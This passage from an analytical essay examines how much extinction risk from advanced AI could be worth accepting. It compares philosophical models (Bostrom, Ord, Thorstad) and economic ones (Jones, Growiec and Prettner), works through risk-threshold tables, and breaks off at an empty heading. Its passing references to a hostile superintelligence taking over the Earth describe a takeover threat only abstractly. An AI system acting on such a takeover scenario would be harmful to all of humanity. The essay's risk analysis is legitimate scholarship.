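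Some losses from extinction do not depend on how many people would have lived. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad mentions unfinished projects and the end of every nation, culture and family. But the case for a very low threshold rests mainly on the number of future lives that would be lost.

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) gives far larger numbers. Bostrom cautiously estimates that the stars of our local supercluster could support 10^23 people at a time, so each second of delay in settling them loses more than ten trillion possible lives. He still concludes that reducing extinction risk matters more than developing technology quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes a tiny share of the future, while extinction loses all of it. By his calculation, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay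 of over 10 million years, which is 1% of a billion years.

The same reasoning limits how much extinction risk is acceptable for getting a technology sooner. If the future lasts a billion years, introducing the technology ten years early gains a hundred-millionth of it, which justifies an added extinction risk of at most 1 in 100 million. This assumes that future lives are worth living, that later lives count as much as earlier ones, and that nothing else threatens humanity during those ten years.

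Toby Ord, another philosopher, drops the last assumption. In *The Precipice* (2020), he puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six and argues that humanity must limit its total risk over its whole future. If the risk stayed at one in six per century, humanity would have about a 16% chance of lasting a thousand years. For an even chance of lasting a million centuries, the risk would have to average about 0.7 in a million per century. A higher risk now is compatible with a long future only if later risks shrink fast enough. If the risk were 5% this century and halved every century after that, the total would never exceed 10%. Under a 10% limit, a regulator would have to treat a 5% risk from AI as half of all the risk humanity could ever take.

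### How later dangers shrink the loss

Thorstad accepts the total view and expected-value reasoning for the sake of argument. He starts from a simple model of Ord's, in which every century of human existence has the same value v and the same risk of extinction r. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)^2 + v(1 − r)^3 + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth four centuries like this one. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

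Suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, and later risks stay the same. Humanity's chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Survival is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for the later ones, which adds up to v/r. The cut is therefore worth

f × r × v/r = f × v

Halving the risk is worth half a century of human existence, whether the risk was 20% or 2%. Halving a higher risk removes more percentage points, but the future it protects has a lower expected value, and the two effects cancel exactly. A cut of a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is higher, because v/r is smaller.

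The model also gives a risk threshold, since v/r is what extinction this century would cost. Take the earlier project whose success is worth 80 million lives, and let each century contain 10 billion lives, or about 100 million births a year. The break-even risk then depends on how dangerous later centuries will be:

| Constant risk per century | Cost of extinction now, in lives | Break-even risk |
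|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 billion | 0.16% |
| 1% | 1 trillion | 8 in 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 10 trillion | 8 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 10^16 | 8 in a billion |

The last row matches the earlier figure for 10^16 future lives. If the population is stable, anyone who uses 10^16 is assuming that extinction risk will stay near one in a million per century. Someone who expects a 20% risk per century and gives future people full weight gets a limit of 0.16%, which is only about six times stricter than the 1% limit for someone who counts only people alive today.

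Constant high risk also weakens Parfit's comparison. Suppose the survivors of his first war needed three centuries to recover, and those centuries were worth nothing. If the risk were 20% per century, 2.44 centuries of expected value would be lost in the first war and another 2.56 if the remaining 1% were killed, so the two steps would be about equally bad. If the risk were 0.1%, about 3 centuries would be lost in the first step and about 997 in the second.

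Thorstad notes that a high extinction risk acts like a discount rate but doesn't imply that later lives matter less. A risk of 20% a century is equivalent to about 0.22% a year.

The value of each century might also grow over time. If it rises by a fixed amount each century, the loss from extinction at a constant 20% risk is equivalent to 25 centuries as valuable as the present one, instead of 5. If value grows with the square of time, the loss is equivalent to 225. The limit for the same project falls to about 0.03% in the first case and 0.004% in the second. If value grew exponentially, by 25% or more every century forever, the loss at a 20% risk would be infinite, and no finite gain would justify any risk. Thorstad finds such growth implausible. If income per person kept rising at 2.1% a year, it would pass $10^100 within 110 centuries, and there is little reason to think that welfare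 rises in proportion to income.

### Will the danger pass?

Many people who think extinction risk is high today don't expect it to stay high. They think humanity is in a "time of perils", a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan, because new technology has made it able to destroy itself. If humanity learns to control that technology, they expect the risk to fall to a low level.

If this is right, the strict limits apply again. Thorstad calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth when the risk is 20% per century during the perils and 0.1% afterwards. If the perils last two centuries, including this one, the cut is worth 16 centuries of human existence. If they last 20 centuries, it is worth 0.4 centuries, and if they last 50, it is worth 0.1, the same as if they never ended. For the project worth 80 million lives, the break-even risk is about 0.001% if the perils last two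 centuries, 0.04% if they last 20 and 0.16% if they last 50.

To explain the difference, he imagines someone with a 20% chance of dying every day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, they should spend heavily on staying alive, because a long life may follow. But if it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

Humanity survived for a very long time before modern technology, and Ord puts the risk from natural causes such as asteroids at only one in 10,000 a century. Most of the danger is therefore recent and man-made, which leaves some hope that people can remove it soon. But Thorstad points out that if new technology causes today's risk, more powerful technology could make later centuries even more dangerous.

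Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Ord thinks a civilisation can acquire virtues such as patience, prudence and unity even if its individual members do not. Thorstad replies that neither says much about why this should happen or how far it would lower the risk. A country with 5% of the world's people already has reason to care about 5% of the loss, so merging it into a world government would make extinction at most twenty times as important to its leaders. Cutting the risk from 20% to 0.1% means reducing it 200-fold. The comparison is rough, because risk need not fall in proportion to concern, but it shows how much better the new institutions would have to be than today's.

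Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their welfare and they have more to lose, so a rational society shifts workers and research towards safety. In his economic model, extinction risk may rise for centuries, but under a range of conditions it eventually falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this among the best arguments for a time of perils but has two main doubts. First, consumption drives the risk in the model, whereas most pessimists blame technology such as engineered diseases and advanced AI. Safety research can also be dangerous in itself, since a system for deflecting asteroids could send one towards the Earth. Second, the model assumes that society spends the right amount on safety, but each country benefits from the others' efforts and so has a reason to leave the work to them.

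Settling other planets would protect humanity against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but those are a small part of the risk. A hostile superintelligence that had taken over the Earth could presumably reach a colony on Mars.

These objections make a short time of perils doubtful, but even an unlikely one can affect the threshold. Suppose a regulator gives a 10% chance to two centuries of danger followed by safety, and a 90% chance to a constant 20% risk of extinction per century. Extinction now loses about 800 centuries of value in the first case and 5 in the second. The average loss is about 84 centuries, so the break-even risk is about 0.01%, down from 0.16% if the regulator were certain of the constant risk. Nearly all of the average loss comes from the optimistic case, so pessimism about the future raises the tolerable risk much less for someone who is unsure of it.

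### AI as a protection against other dangers

Thorstad deliberately sets aside one way in which the perils might end, which is that AI itself ends them. For AI policy this is the most important case. If successful AI cut the risk of every later century by a fraction f, the future after this century would be worth 1/(1 − f) times as much. The break-even risk p* then satisfies

(1 − p*) / (1 − f) = 1, so p* = f

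An AI that cut the risk of extinction in every later century by a tenth would justify accepting up to a 10% chance of extinction now. This limit is the same however much a century is worth and however high the risk was to begin with. If AI cut the risk from 20% a century to 0.1%, the limit would be 99.5%.

Hardly anyone would accept that gamble. The comparison behind it is also unfair, because it assumes that humanity would stay in danger forever without this AI. If the danger would end anyway after two more centuries, the limit would be about 36%. Ord's figures also give a rough estimate of the risk of waiting twenty years to build a safer system. Most of his one-in-six risk comes from AI, which he puts at one in ten. The other risks total roughly 7% a century, or about 1.4% over twenty years. Waiting would therefore be worthwhile if it lowered the risk from AI by more than 1.4 percentage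 points.

Aaronson's Faust parameter, which he wrote "might be as high as 0.02", is a less direct example of this reasoning than Häggström's account suggests. When Aaronson proposed the term in *Should GPT exist?* (2023), the benefit in exchange for the risk was that everyone would learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, not safety from other dangers.

If 2% is Aaronson's break-even risk, those answers are worth one forty-ninth of what extinction would destroy. That is about 160 million lives if only people alive today count, and about 200 trillion if 10^16 future lives count too. Aaronson was describing his curiosity, not doing this calculation, but someone who gave future people full weight could accept that risk only if they believed the answers would also improve future lives enormously.

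He made the argument about other dangers in his next post, *Why am I not terrified of AI?* Some readers had mistaken the 2%, the risk he would accept, for his estimate of the risk. Asked for an estimate, he said there was about a 2% chance that the AI race would play a central part in human extinction, and a similar or higher chance that it would play a central part in saving humanity. Even before AI, he had thought the chance of an existential catastrophe this century from nuclear war, climate change or ecosystem collapse was much higher than 2%. He favoured going ahead with extreme caution.

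For someone who cares mainly about the long future, an equal chance of saving humanity offsets the chance of ending it. If AI had a 2% chance of ending humanity, building it would be worthwhile if it had a 3% chance of saving humanity, but not if that chance were 1%. Aaronson acknowledged that explanations of such probabilities end in "made-up numbers", and an error of one percentage point could reverse the decision.

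He has since become more worried. In 2025 he wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a review of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that building a sufficiently powerful AI would kill everyone. He was much less sure of doom than they were but wanted governments to be more cautious. By August 2026 AI was solving major open problems in mathematics, and in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* he questioned whether he would even want the solutions if getting them destroyed mathematics and science as human practices. A month later, in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, he wrote that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge facing civilisation. He gave no new figure for his Faust parameter in either of these 2026 posts, but in October, in *The Mathocalypse*, he called on mathematicians and computer scientists to press AI companies over the pace of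 progress and the danger of a catastrophe.

### If the future is worth less

A long future makes extinction worse only if that future is good. Bostrom treats a good future as a modest assumption, because people commonly think that most lives today are worth living, and a civilisation able to settle the stars could probably give its members decent conditions. But it might choose not to, just as rich countries treat farm animals far worse than they could afford to. A future civilisation might create huge numbers of minds with as little concern for their welfare.

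Suppose there is an 80% chance of a good future and a 20% chance of one in which suffering outweighs happiness. If the bad future would be four times as bad as the other would be good, the expected value of the future is zero. The loss from extinction is then limited to the 8 billion people alive today, and the break-even risk in the running example returns to 1%. If the bad future is worse than that, or if relieving suffering matters more than creating happiness, losing the future could count as a gain.

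This wouldn't necessarily make someone with such a view more relaxed about AI. An AI disaster could leave a world full of suffering minds, which on this view would be worse than extinction. A limit on the probability of extinction would not cover that outcome, which would need its own, probably stricter limit.

The philosopher William MacAskill (2025) has a milder worry, that most futures in which humanity survives would still fall far short of what was possible. Suppose that without AI the future would be 10% as good as it could be. If AI raised this to 12%, the break-even risk of extinction would be one in six, because a five-in-six chance of 12% is worth the same on average as a certain 10%. If AI instead gave power permanently to a few people and lowered the figure to 8%, building it would be a mistake even with no risk of extinction. MacAskill's view can therefore support a looser or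 a tighter limit, depending on how successful AI would change the quality of the future. The usual definition of existential catastrophe already includes a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, but a threshold stated only in deaths would not count that loss.

Bostrom also considered a person-affecting view, on which only the deaths matter. If none of the 6 billion people then alive could expect to benefit from settling space, sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of them. He compared this loss to poverty, hunger and disease, and concluded that preventing it would be very important but would not override everything else.

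People often measure the harm in this way without defending it as a theory. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains the appeal of AI safety work by pointing out that a 0.1% cut in the risk would save over eight million lives on average. This figure leaves out everyone not yet born. If each later century carried a 20% risk of extinction, the same cut would save the equivalent of 50 million lives, and if there were 10^16 future lives, it would save 10 trillion. Gowers doesn't need to settle which figure is correct, because eight million lives are already enough to justify the effort.

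### Tiny chances of a vast loss

In calculations at the other extreme, the size of the future outweighs every other consideration. If the 10^23 people in Bostrom's cautious estimate each lived for a century and were replaced for a billion years, 10^30 people would live in all. Lowering the risk of extinction by 1 in 10^20 would then save 10 billion lives on average. By this calculation, that would be better than a guarantee of preventing a disaster that would kill 7 billion people but leave humanity able to recover.

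Many philosophers call this fanaticism and take it as a sign that something has gone wrong. Bostrom later illustrated it with an unarmed mugger who promises to use magic powers to provide an enormous amount of happiness in return for a wallet. The mugger can always make up for the victim's doubt by promising more. A regulator who multiplied probabilities by stakes without limit would be vulnerable in the same way to anyone who could describe a large enough future.

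High extinction risk in later centuries would reduce the problem. In Thorstad's simple model, cutting this century's risk by a trillionth of its level is worth a trillionth of a century, and he suggests that lifting several people out of poverty may be worth more. But this answer works only for someone who is sure of the model, because even a one-in-a-million chance that 10^30 people will live adds 10^24 to the expected number of future lives.

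One response is to ignore any probability below some cut-off. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas illustrate the problem with a series of trades. Somebody starts out certain of a good life, and each trade lowers their chance of a reward by 0.1% but makes the reward vastly greater. Each trade seems sensible, yet after 10,000 of them the chance of getting anything is about 1 in 22,000. A person who refuses to end up there has to reject one of the trades, although it looked as good as the one before. Another response is to set a limit on how bad any loss can be. But once a loss is close to the limit, losing another trillion lives would make it almost no worse, which is hard to reconcile with giving every future person full weight.

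None of this helps defend a 5% chance of extinction, which already amounts to 400 million expected deaths among people now alive. But a regulator could reasonably refuse to tighten a limit from one in a million to one in a billion or below because of the vast number of possible future people, provided the limit covers the total risk from AI and not each model separately.

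## Economic models of growth against extinction risk

The running example assumed a gain of 80 million lives. Some economists have instead tried to estimate the gain from AI, based on how much richer it might make people and what the extra wealth would be worth to them. In the best-known attempt, *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asked what risk of extinction would be worth taking for economic growth of 10% a year, five times the American average of the past 150 years. A revised version appeared in a journal as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024). In both versions, an imaginary social planner adds up everyone's welfare and picks the option with the highest expected total.

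### How long to run a dangerous AI

In Jones's first model, the planner chooses how many years to run an advanced AI. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption (what they spend on goods and services) by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone, a figure Jones describes as "completely made up". To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once, and that the survivors then consume the same amount every year forever.

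To weigh consumption against lives, he starts from a value of a statistical life of about $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, this comes to $250,000 per year of life. Americans consume about $40,000 each a year, so a year of life is worth about six years' consumption. Call this ratio v. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

δ × v × N/ρ ≤ g × N/ρ

where δ is the yearly risk of extinction, g is the growth rate, N is the population and ρ is the discount rate. The left side is the expected loss of life and the right side is the value of the extra growth. N/ρ is on both sides and cancels, so the answer doesn't depend on how many people there are or how much the planner cares about the future. Everyone who would lose their life in a catastrophe would also be richer if there were none. The size of the future cancelled earlier for a similar reason, when AI raised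 humanity's chance of survival.

This leaves the condition that v is at most g/δ, which is 10. At today's v of 6, another year with the AI costs 6% of a year's consumption and adds 10%, so the planner goes ahead. As people get richer, money matters less to them compared with staying alive, so v rises, and the planner stops using the AI when v reaches 10.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Economists measure this with the coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ, or curvature for short. At a curvature of 1, utility (economists' measure of well-being) is logarithmic, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. At a curvature of 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

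With log utility, v doesn't reach 10 until consumption is 55 times today's level. That takes 40 years, and the total risk is

1 − e^(−0.01 × 40) ≈ 33%

With a curvature of 2, consumption has to rise by only 57%, which takes four and a half years and carries a 4% extinction risk. With a curvature of 3, the risk is about 2%. If the AI is twice as dangerous, at 2% a year, g/δ is 5. This is below v's starting value of 6, so the planner never turns the AI on at any of these curvatures.

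Acceptable risk also depends on a person's wealth. With a curvature of 2, v is 2.5 for someone who consumes half the American average, and that person would want to run the AI for about 11 years, at a total risk of 11%. For someone who consumes twice the average, v is 13, and even the first year is too dangerous. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, Jones adds that the entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. People can therefore want very different risk limits even if they agree on the value of future generations and the probabilities.

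### What unlimited wealth is worth

In Jones's second, more realistic model, growth takes time, people are born and die, and the economy grows by 2% a year even without AI. The planner either deploys AI once and for all or never does, and the extinction risk arises only at the moment of deployment. The cutoff is the highest risk worth taking, at which deploying AI and never deploying it are equally good.

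Suppose AI would make consumption unlimited overnight. With log utility this is infinitely good, so the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that result unappealing and concentrates on curvatures above 1, where utility has a ceiling. With a curvature of 2 and a v of 6, the utility of a year is

7 − 1/c

where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. A year of life today is worth 6, and no amount of money can make it worth more than 7.

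The planner adds up the utility of everyone alive at each date and discounts it at an effective rate D, which is pure time preference minus the birth rate plus the death rate. Births reduce the effective rate because they add people whose welfare counts, and deaths increase it. In the main example D is 2%, of which 1% is the yearly death rate. For each person alive today, the two futures are worth

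with AI: 7/D

without AI: 7/D − 1/(D + g)

The last term is the shortfall from the ceiling, which ordinary growth reduces by 2% a year. The cutoff is the gain from AI as a share of the value of the future with AI:

p* = [1/(D + g)] / (7/D) = 1/7 × 1/(1 + g/D)

The same steps for any curvature above 1 give

p* = 1/(1 + (γ − 1)v) × 1/(1 + (γ − 1)g/D)

The first fraction is the share of the greatest possible utility that people lack today. The second is the share of that shortfall that would remain without AI, averaged over the discounted future. With γ = 2, v = 6 and g = 2%, the cutoff is 7.1% when D is 2% and 3.1% when D is 0.55%.

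A more patient planner accepts less risk here because the possible gain is limited, while the possible loss grows without limit as D falls. Even with no discounting, unlimited wealth starting today would be worth only about seven more years of life at the ceiling for the whole population, since ordinary growth would eventually have made people nearly as well off. The future at stake is worth 1/D years of such life. With a stable population, no pure time preference and a one-in-a-million risk per century of extinction from other causes, D is one in 100 million a year and the cutoff is about 7 in 100 million. That is only about nine times the limit of 8 in a billion for the project worth 80 million lives, even though the gain is now unlimited wealth.

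In *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, a summary and extension of Jones's paper, Tom Houlden (2024) reports the economist Philip Trammell's objection that new products may raise the ceiling over time. For example, a person with infinite wealth a thousand years ago couldn't have bought modern medicine. If AI invented products that raised the ceiling, the gain would be larger than in Jones's formula.

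### Longer lives reverse the effect of patience

An AI that made everyone rich might also cure cancer and heart disease. Jones therefore considers a version in which AI halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. For a D of 2% without AI, the cutoffs are as follows:

| Curvature | 10% growth, same death rate | Unlimited consumption, same death rate | Unlimited consumption, death rate halved |
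|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly log) | 35% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

At the higher curvatures of the utility function, longer lives are worth far more than going from fast growth to unlimited consumption. Utility from consumption has an upper bound, so extra consumption soon adds little, while each extra year of life adds as much as the last, apart from discounting.

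Making the planner care more about the future can lower or raise the cutoff for acceptable extinction risk, depending on whether AI also extends lives. With a curvature of 2 and unlimited consumption, it lowers the cutoff from 7.1% to 3.1% if people live as long as before, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI halves the death rate.

The reason is that the death rate is part of D. A future with constant utility is worth 1/D, so if consumption is set aside, the cutoff is

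p* = 1 − (D with AI)/(D without AI)

Halving the death rate lowers D by half a percentage point. For the less patient planner, D falls from 2% to 1.5%, which alone gives a cutoff of 25%. For the more patient planner, D falls from 0.55% to 0.05%, which alone gives a cutoff of 91%. Unlimited consumption adds the other five points to the less patient planner's cutoff and almost nothing to the more patient planner's. Measured in years at the ceiling, the less patient planner compares a future worth 67 years with one worth 46, while the more patient planner compares 2,000 years with 176.

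Much of this gain consists of extra people. Jones keeps the birth rate constant, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. After 1,000 years there would be about 150 times as many people as without AI. Even on a mild person-affecting view, most of this gain would not count.

Jones acknowledges the issue and gives a second example, in which the same number of people are born every year. Doubling their lifespan then doubles the population, and a planner who doesn't discount would accept a risk of up to 50%. In a later version, which Houlden describes, the planner discounts later generations at one rate while individuals discount their own later years at another. If individuals discount at 1% a year, life is worth 50 years to someone with a 1% annual death rate and about 67 years to someone with a 0.5% rate. Doubling life expectancy therefore justifies a risk of up to 25%.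 In the slides *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) confirms that the published cutoff is still about 25% when the planner gives later generations full weight. The 91% figure appears only in the 2023 version.

All these cutoffs assume that people will never get the longer lives without AI. Suppose that in the example with constant births, ordinary medicine would have doubled lifespans a century later anyway. AI then brings the improvement forward by 100 years, a gain equal to 50 years of the future at the larger population. If humanity would otherwise last a million years, a planner who doesn't discount should accept a risk of only about 1 in 20,000. The risk this planner should accept therefore depends on a forecast about medicine as well as on the value of future lives. People alive now have a different reason to hurry, because they may not live another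 century. Bostrom examines this reason in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

### Why Growiec and Prettner are so much stricter

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compare growth of 1.75% a year without AI with growth of 5 to 40% under an AI that has taken over the main decisions in the economy. They assume that people live in growing abundance forever if the AI's goals fit human welfare, and that everyone dies at once if they don't. At 30% growth and a discount rate of 3%, the planner accepts a 45% chance of extinction with log utility, but only 0.28% with a utility curvature of 1.5 and about 0.001% with a curvature of 2. One passage gives the middle figure as "0.0028%", but their table lists a probability of 0.0028, which is 0.28%, and their discussion also uses 0.28%.

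For a curvature of 2, Jones's cutoffs are several thousand times higher. Most of the gap comes from how much a year of life is worth. Growiec and Prettner use the utility function

u(C) = (C^(1 − θ) − 1)/(1 − θ)

where θ is the curvature and C is consumption as a multiple of the least a person needs to survive. Utility is zero at that minimum, the same as being dead. Jones instead adds a constant to utility and chooses it so that a year of life is worth six years' consumption. Growiec and Prettner have no such constant, so the value of a year of life follows from how far people are above subsistence. Dividing utility by the value of consumption gives

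v = ln C with log utility

v = 2(√C − 1) with a curvature of 1.5

v = C − 1 with a curvature of 2

Their results fit a present C of about 47,000. With Jones's figure of $40,000 for yearly consumption, that value implies that a person could survive on less than a dollar a year. It also implies a very high value for a year of life. The last column of this table recalculates their cutoffs with a year of life worth six years' consumption, as in Jones's model, and everything else unchanged.

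| Curvature | Value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Growiec and Prettner's cutoff | Cutoff if a year of life is worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log) | 10.8 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 8% |

At a curvature of 2, one year of one American's life would be worth about $1.9 billion. People's choices about jobs, cars and medical care imply a far lower value, much closer to Jones's figure of $250,000. The 0.001% figure is therefore weak evidence of how much risk people would want to take. Growiec and Prettner conclude that a planner with realistic risk aversion would avoid such an AI unless it were almost completely safe, but with Jones's value for a year of life, the same model would allow a risk of 8% or 16%.

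They also write that a more patient population would accept a higher risk of immediate extinction. Their own table supports this for log utility but shows the reverse for a curvature of 2. At 30% growth the cutoffs are:

| Discount rate | Log utility | Curvature of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 0.0013% |
| 3% | 45% | 0.0012% |
| 1% | 69% | 0.0007% |
| 0.2% | 88% | 0.0002% |

With log utility, the gap in well-being between growing at 30% and at 1.75% a year keeps widening, so most of the gain comes in later years, which a patient planner weights more heavily. With a curvature of 2, well-being approaches the same ceiling at either growth rate. After a few centuries AI can add little more, while extinction would still eliminate all future well-being. Patience can therefore loosen the limit on acceptable risk even when nobody lives longer, but only if each doubling of wealth keeps adding the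 same amount to well-being. Thorstad's doubts about endless growth apply even more strongly at 30% a year.

Growiec and Prettner also calculate how far away guaranteed extinction would have to be for the planner to accept it. With a curvature of 1.5 and the same 3% discount rate, it would have to be at least 196 years away. At that rate, everything after year 196 makes up only 0.28% of the value of the future, which equals the risk of immediate catastrophe the planner would accept. Lowering the discount rate to 1% raises the minimum to 613 years. Anyone who finds it monstrous to doom humanity in two centuries in exchange for faster growth has a reason to reject the 3% rate and any risk threshold that depends on it.

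Even a planner who would accept a large risk may sacrifice a great deal to avoid it. With log utility, the planner who would take a 45% risk rather than give up AI would also sacrifice 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk. At 30% growth, the economy would make up the lost consumption in about seven years, which helps explain why the planner would accept such a large sacrifice. Like the earlier break-even figures, the 45% figure assumes that the only alternative to building the AI is never building it.

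### If AI changes the number of people

Houlden added population growth to Jones's first model. If the population grows at a rate n while the AI is running, the planner should stop when

v = g/(δ − n)

Population growth offsets extinction risk one for one. Suppose the AI carries a 2% yearly extinction risk, which was too high for the planner to turn it on in Jones's version, but also makes the population grow by 1% a year. The planner then treats it like an AI with a 1% risk and, with log utility, runs it for 40 years, at a total extinction risk of 55%. If population growth (n) is at least as high as the yearly risk (δ), the planner never has a reason to stop. This follows from the total view. Someone with a person-affecting view would leave population growth out of the calculation and keep the AI off.

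In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, the blogger harsimony (2024) made the same change to the second model, with AI raising population growth from 1% to 2% a year. Counting each extra person fully raised the acceptable risk from Jones's 30% to 52%. With still faster population growth, the formula gave impossible values above 100%. harsimony then let extra people add less and less value as the population grows, much as extra consumption does. The acceptable risk is 36% if value rises with the logarithm of the population, and 8% if it levels off faster, in which case further growth from today's population hardly affects the result. The range from 8% to 52% comes entirely from different assumptions about the value of adding people to a world that already has billions.

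### What happens without AI

These limits also depend on how much growth the planner expects without AI. Jones's first model assumes none, which makes AI look better than it should. When Houlden allowed the economy to grow by 2% a year outside the AI period, the optimal time to run the AI fell from 37 years to 15 in one case with nearly logarithmic utility. With a different discount rate, the planner no longer turned the AI on. N/ρ no longer cancels once there is growth without AI, so the discount rate affects even this simple decision.

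Houlden also considered a six-month pause that would lower the yearly extinction risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, for an AI that brings 30% growth. The pause was worthwhile only when curvature was low and either the planner was patient or the pause cut the risk to 0.9%. With a higher curvature, the planner runs the AI for just a few years anyway, so a slightly lower yearly risk brings little benefit.

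In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) doubt that growth and survival usually conflict in the long run. Suppose the time of perils lasts 50 years, with a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe, for a total risk of 39%. If everything develops twice as fast, the perils last 25 years and, at the same yearly risk, the total falls to 22%. If the danger never passes, catastrophe is eventually certain at any speed, so faster development doesn't make it more likely.

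This assumes that safety improves as quickly as everything else. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which one dangerous technology speeds up but the protection against it does not, and humanity's chance of long-term survival falls to zero. Their main result also applies to dangers that last as long as humanity stays at a given level of technology, whereas Jones's second model is about a single gamble at the moment of deployment. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's analysis, taking such a gamble sooner doesn't change the risk unless better policy makes the gamble safer, while never taking it avoids the risk.

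### Ten percent of people or a ten percent chance of extinction

Jones ends with the caveat that his planner gives equal weight to a 10% chance that everyone dies and the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person faces a 10% chance of death either way. He notes that many people think the chance of extinction is worse, and their view would lead to stricter limits. Parfit's comparison of the two nuclear wars rests on the same intuition.

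The assumption matters most when AI lengthens lives. Suppose AI lowers the ordinary death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year but adds a 0.4% yearly chance of extinction. Each person's total yearly risk of death falls from 1% to 0.9%, so everyone can expect to live longer. Yet over a century humanity has a 33% chance of dying out. Jones's planner would approve, because the planner considers only each person's total risk of death.

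In *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), Growiec and Prettner give a reason for treating the risk of extinction differently from the risk of one's own death. A person who dies can leave children behind, but extinction kills the children too. They find that having children can make up for at least part of the risk of one's own death, while the risk of extinction always makes people more impatient. They suggest that economists can raise the discount rate to represent a society that fears extinction more than its probability warrants. But at a curvature of 2, a higher discount rate makes their planner slightly more willing to risk immediate extinction, which is the opposite of what someone who thinks extinction is especially bad would want.

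A more direct method is to add a separate loss for extinction. If that loss were as large as the value the planner already assigns to the future with AI, it would halve every cutoff in Jones's second model, from 7.1% to about 3.6% for unlimited consumption and from 30% to 15% if people also lived twice as long. To lower the 7.1% cutoff to one in a million, the added loss would need to be about 70,000 times that value.

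## Counting only people alive today: Bostrom's calculation

Jones's planner counts people who will be born later, so part of the gain from longer lives comes from there being more people. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper from February 2026, Nick Bostrom leaves those people out and asks what would be best for everyone alive now. His earlier *Astronomical Waste* gave future generations full weight.

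Critics have compared building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to a dangerous operation for severe heart disease. The operation may kill the patient, but without it the disease will. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects a successful superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

### Forty years against 1,400

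The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that after a successful launch everyone's yearly risk of death would stay at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or x is below 97.1%. This is the earlier break-even formula with a gain of 1,360 years and a loss of 40. If AI added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left, the break-even risk would be 33.3%, or 66.7% if life also became twice as good.

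The calculation shows that life expectancy can rise even when the launch will probably kill everyone. With a 96% chance of dying today and a 4% chance of living for 1,400 years, the average is 56 years. The calculation does not show that anyone should take that gamble. When a reader of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* treated 97% as the acceptable risk under the model, Bostrom replied that calling it "acceptable" would risk being highly misleading, because the model leaves out who gets the extra years and whether each is worth as much as the last. However, his table of these figures is headed "Acceptable AI-risk", which invites that reading.

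### How long to wait

Developers could also launch later, after more safety work. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* represents a remaining life expectancy of 40 years as a constant 2.5% risk of death each year in its main model, so during each year of delay, 2.5% of people die before they have a chance at a very long life.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 50% and safety work cuts it by a tenth each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk by 5 percentage points. The people who die in that year lose a 50% chance of a long life, which amounts to 1.25 points, so waiting is worthwhile. Once the risk is down to 20%, waiting another year lowers it by only 2 points. The people who die in that year lose an 80% chance of a long life, which also amounts to 2 points, so this is roughly the time to launch.

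Rearranged, Bostrom's formula for the best delay says to launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly risk of death now, m₁ is the yearly risk after a successful launch and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe. This is a risk threshold, and it doesn't depend on how high the risk was at the start.

| Yearly cut in the risk | Launch once the risk is at or below | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
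|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

When safety progress is slow, an early launch is best because waiting achieves little. When progress is very fast, a fairly early launch is best because the work is soon done. The longest waits come at rates in between, when the starting risk is high. Bostrom's published delay of 14.3 years for a starting risk of 95% and a 1% yearly reduction in risk is wrong. A reader who reran the model found 31.4 years, which matches the formula.

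### Why discounting can work in both directions

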